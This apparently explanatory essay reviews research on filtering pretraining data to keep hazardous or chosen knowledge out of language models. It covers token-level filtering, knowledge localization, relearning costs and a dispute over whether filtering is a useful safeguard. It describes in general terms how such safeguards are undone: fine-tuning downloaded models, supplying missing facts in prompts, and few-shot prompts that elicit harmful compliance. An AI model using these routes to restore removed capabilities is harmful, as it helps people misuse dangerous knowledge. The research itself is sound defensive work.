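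Poor transcription of old text is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. The researchers estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Current models are far more capable. Zhang notes that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No document contained the answer, but the AI derived it from what the documents did contain. Mullainathan regards this as a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't rely on brute force, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

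### What a fair test would need

The simplest way to test whether a model can rediscover an omitted fact would be to tell one of today's strongest models to forget what it knows about some discovery. Models are bad at this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, cites a measurement in which telling a model to ignore its knowledge left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance. It also cites evidence that models recall past economic figures even when told to use only information from before an earlier cutoff date. A model that seems to rediscover something under such instructions may just be remembering it.

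A fair test therefore needs a model that was not trained on the answer but reasons about as well as current ones. Cutting off all text after 1911 makes this almost impossible, because it removes most of the material a model could learn to reason from. Removing one recent discovery and its consequences from a modern corpus would leave far more of that material. The model should also have time to reason at length and be able to check its guesses by calculation, since answers given without written-out reasoning understate what a reasoning model can derive.

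The researchers would also have to tell whether the model worked the discovery out or learned it from text that escaped removal. They could remove some arbitrary facts from the same documents, such as the dates of experiments or the serial numbers of instruments. If the model recalls these facts more often than chance allows, some of the removed text has survived. If it gets the discovery right and these facts wrong, it more likely worked the discovery out, although surviving text could still have taught it the gist without the details, as happened with Talkie and the New Deal. Training a second model of the same size on the full corpus would show how many of these facts a model could have learned if none had been removed.

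## What experiments on filtered training text show

Researchers have also tested the effect of omitting whole subjects by comparing models trained with and without text about them. Most of these experiments use a harmless subject, such as medicine, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so that the researchers can publish their data and methods.

### Filtering out biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models in this way and tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are somewhat related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Their filter started from a list of about 6,000 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained at most one of these terms and stayed in the corpus. A small classifier then checked the others and kept those that were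 really about something else. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the list and removed 8.4% of documents from most of the training text and 9.4% from the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional material. The weak filter also used the classifier in that last stage, which cut removals there to 5%.

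An ordinary multiple-choice score on WMDP-Bio is a poor measure of a model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test that presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, and did worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions.

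The models' general abilities hardly changed. The strong filter slightly lowered scores on exams in other subjects, and the weak one did no clear harm. This is surprising for such a crude filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter catches 98% of the documents it is meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flags are about the subject.

The result supports the argument's conclusion, though the conditions were favourable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, where guessing gets 25%. It is easier to prevent a model from learning a subject if it would have learned only some of it without filtering.

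Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had less success. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% cut they report. But the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that knows it well.

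The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training on its output. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what counted as harmful, did best, slightly ahead of a much smaller model trained for the task. Yet when they added a classifier prompted in the same way as a second step after the small model, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge at all in the model trained on the filtered text. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They also found that filters that removed too much mainly affected ordinary chemistry and biology.

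### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text by classifying each token separately rather than keeping or removing whole pages. A page about growing vegetables in water, for example, may contain one sentence about salmonella. Removing the page would also remove the gardening text, while keeping it would leave the medical sentence in the training data. In one version of their method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the version behind their main result, a placeholder replaces those tokens.

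They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the amount of computing used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the amount with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical articles. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 when the filter removed whole documents.

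These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model's loss is about 57% higher than that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, and a 30-fold slowdown means that it is about 19% higher.

Filtering out tokens and filtering out whole documents both brought the 1.8-billion-parameter models down to about chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. When the models answered health questions in their own words, the token-filtered ones scored at most a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered one, while removing documents had a milder effect. One token-filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in other subjects held up, apart from a small drop in biology.

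Token filtering depends heavily on good labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. Setting a weak classifier to remove far more text partly made up for its errors, but made the models worse at everything else.

### Relearning as a measure of distance

After filtering a subject out of the training text, researchers can fine-tune the model on text about that subject and record how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model. This amount can serve as a rough measure of how much of the omitted detail can't be inferred from the general science that remained. If general science nearly determined the specifics, their conditional complexity would be low, and a little extra text might be enough. If they were mostly arbitrary, the model would have to learn them one by one.

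O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens from biology papers like those the exam questions came from. The models improved over 10,000 updates but still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model had before any fine-tuning. The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. Fine-tuning soon restored that model's knowledge, even with ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't improve the filtered models at all. Evidently the knowledge was still in the model after circuit breaking, whereas filtering had prevented the models from learning most of it.

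The 305 million tokens came from two passes through the papers, so a fact stated once in a single paper appeared only twice in training. Lu and Zhang's models needed 10 to 100 exposures for most facts when trained on web text. The slow relearning may therefore reflect how many exposures a fact needs as well as how far it lies from general science. Rewriting the papers in many different ways might allow more relearning from the same source material.

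That source material may be the hardest part to obtain. Each fine-tuning run took only about 17 hours on two processors, but making the WMDP questions and collections of papers cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly hazardous text to be harder to assemble.

Shilov and colleagues designed a different method, knowledge localization, for cases where some labels are wrong. They reserve a small part of each layer, such as 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units, for the subject they want to remove. Text labeled as biology can change only this part. Some of the other text trains the network with the reserved part switched off, and text without a reliable label can change everything. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what the model stored there.

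Confining a subject to one part of the network and then deleting that part works better than filtering when labels are missing, because unlabelled biology text also tends to change the part that has already specialised in biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

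The larger test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, or about 137 million tokens. A model trained without them needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, about 60% of the amount the filter had removed, so the rest of Wikipedia had given it only a limited head start. Localization raised the amount of biology text needed to 92 million tokens, as did a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

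Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus of web pages. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed for relearning from 0.10 million to 2.09 million and did little harm to predictions of non-medical text.

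| Study | Model and omitted subject | What counts as catching up | Relearning cost after filtering | Relearning cost with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biology related to threats | The unfiltered model's exam score | Not reached after 305 million tokens | Much lower with circuit breaking |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology | The unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens | 92 million with localization, 13 million with unlearning after training |
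| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters, medicine | The unfiltered model's loss on medical research articles | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million with suppression, 0.15 million with unlearning after training |

The 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning text are about the length of a short novel. The filter had removed roughly 4 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning text can't have contained more than a tiny part of the missing medicine. It probably taught the model how medical research articles are written. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on web pages, and fine-tuning on research articles could lower their loss on similar articles without teaching them many facts. The models that Shilov and colleagues trained had already learned Wikipedia's style, and style helps little with exam questions. Measures of relearning based on loss can therefore mix a quickly learned regularity, such as style,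 with slowly learned facts.

The amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up also depends on the kind of filter and the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text to catch up as one that had unlearned medicine after training. A model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens needed 13 times as much. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, whichever method the researchers had used.

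### Facts in the prompt

Filtering training text controls which facts a model stores but has little effect on its ability to understand text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. They had learned enough English and general biology to find an answer in the abstract.

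Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made models worse at answering questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no model the researchers tested withstood being fine-tuned on the subject and then given the abstracts along with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues argued that models might add little in such cases, since a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without it. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that summarises one page than for an agent that can find hundreds of papers, compare them and plan experiments. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. It could connect the model to a restricted database for approved scientists and offer everyone else the same model without the database.

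### Why behaviour is harder to remove

Filtering has worked less well against behaviour, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. Two studies in 2025, one by Maini and colleagues, reported that after safety training, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into such behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. A prompt with several examples of bad behaviour could also lead the filtered models to continue it.

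O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas toxic behaviour requires no precise knowledge. This fits the distinction between arbitrary facts and regularities. A model can learn what an insult is from novels, court reports and advice on bullying, and the words in insults also appear in polite text. Complying with a harmful request takes the same skill as complying with a harmless one. The text left after filtering therefore contains nearly everything the behaviour requires. A few examples are enough to elicit it, but they would not enable a model to give the result of a laboratory measurement it had never seen.

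The teams that studied toxic text proposed another explanation: a model has to know what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it. Rathi and Radford found no such problem when they used token filtering to remove medical knowledge. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They think it only had to recognise that medical words were unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in context. A model trained on data from which whole medical documents had been removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

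### The disagreement over filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had considered filtering training data as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided it wasn't the right fit. Wei acknowledged that filtering has one main attraction: nobody can extract knowledge from a model that doesn't have it, even by stealing the model. But removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that making it work would mean removing so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

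Kyle O'Brien, who led the training and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei had left out the details needed to judge these findings: how elaborate the filters were, whether Anthropic had trained models for the purpose or extrapolated from simpler tests, and whether the tests resembled textbook exams or practical work. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents. In O'Brien's experiments, replacing them with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

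The two sides can describe the drop that Chen and colleagues reported differently, because it is a third of the model's margin over chance but also less than three questions in a hundred. Anthropic hasn't published the tests behind Wei's post, so we can't tell whether they gave similar results. Several differences between the published experiments and Anthropic's concerns could still explain much of the disagreement.

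The WMDP-Bio exam mostly measures whether a model can recall particular background facts. Helping with a practical task also involves planning, interpreting failed experiments and suggesting substitutes, much of which a model can learn from ordinary science. Removing specific documents from the training text could therefore reduce the exam score to chance while leaving much of the model's ability to give practical help intact.

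Model size also matters, although the published trends look encouraging at first. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* later reported how a related method called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, scales. GRAM adds a separate group of units for each sensitive subject, and text about that subject can change only those units. Developers can then delete the group or leave it in place. At all seven sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the group worked as well as filtering, and the gap between models with and without the group widened with model size.

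Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept getting better at predicting medical text as they grew, even though they fell further behind unfiltered ones. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000 times, a filtered model trained with a million times the computing of their largest one would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the computing of that largest model, and better than any model in the experiment. A slowdown that continued to grow would reduce this effect. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that a filter missed. Neither they nor Anthropic tested a model anywhere near the size of today's best.

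A narrow subject can also be rare without being arbitrary. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from published work that filtering whole fields of science or engineering gives more lasting protection than filtering niche topics. This is compatible with the idea that rare specifics are the easiest things to leave out, because a niche topic shares most of its concepts and methods with the field around it. A model that knows the field therefore has little left to learn, and filtering the whole field removes that head start. Wei's observation that narrow filtering had small effects fits this explanation, but it doesn't imply that a model could recover an arbitrary fact, such as a serial number, from the rest of the field.

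Hacking may be similar, because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is in the three-trillion-parameter class, and Moonshot planned to release it for anyone to download. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used in further training, while trying to keep general programming skills. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model.

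Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger than the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and filtering had a far smaller effect on it. We can't attribute the difference to size alone, because the subject, the test and the filter were also different. Results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss are similarly hard to interpret. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training text. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective, but they note that developers often don't disclose how much text they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

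The two positions differ least on tools. The experiment with abstracts supports Wei's concern, since a model that can search doesn't need to store facts that are available online. In autumn 2026, a member of the *Deep Ignorance* team wrote that the paper may have made filtering look too promising, because attackers can fine-tune a downloadable model or put the missing information in its prompt. Filtering still withholds facts that the model can't look up, and it makes misuse harder for people who lack good material to fine-tune on.

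To reduce the harm to science, O'Brien also suggested that a developer could train one model on filtered text for most users, then continue training a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. GRAM would make this cheaper, since one training run with four removable subjects gives 16 combinations. But Anthropic has measured GRAM's effect only on next-token prediction, and acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.
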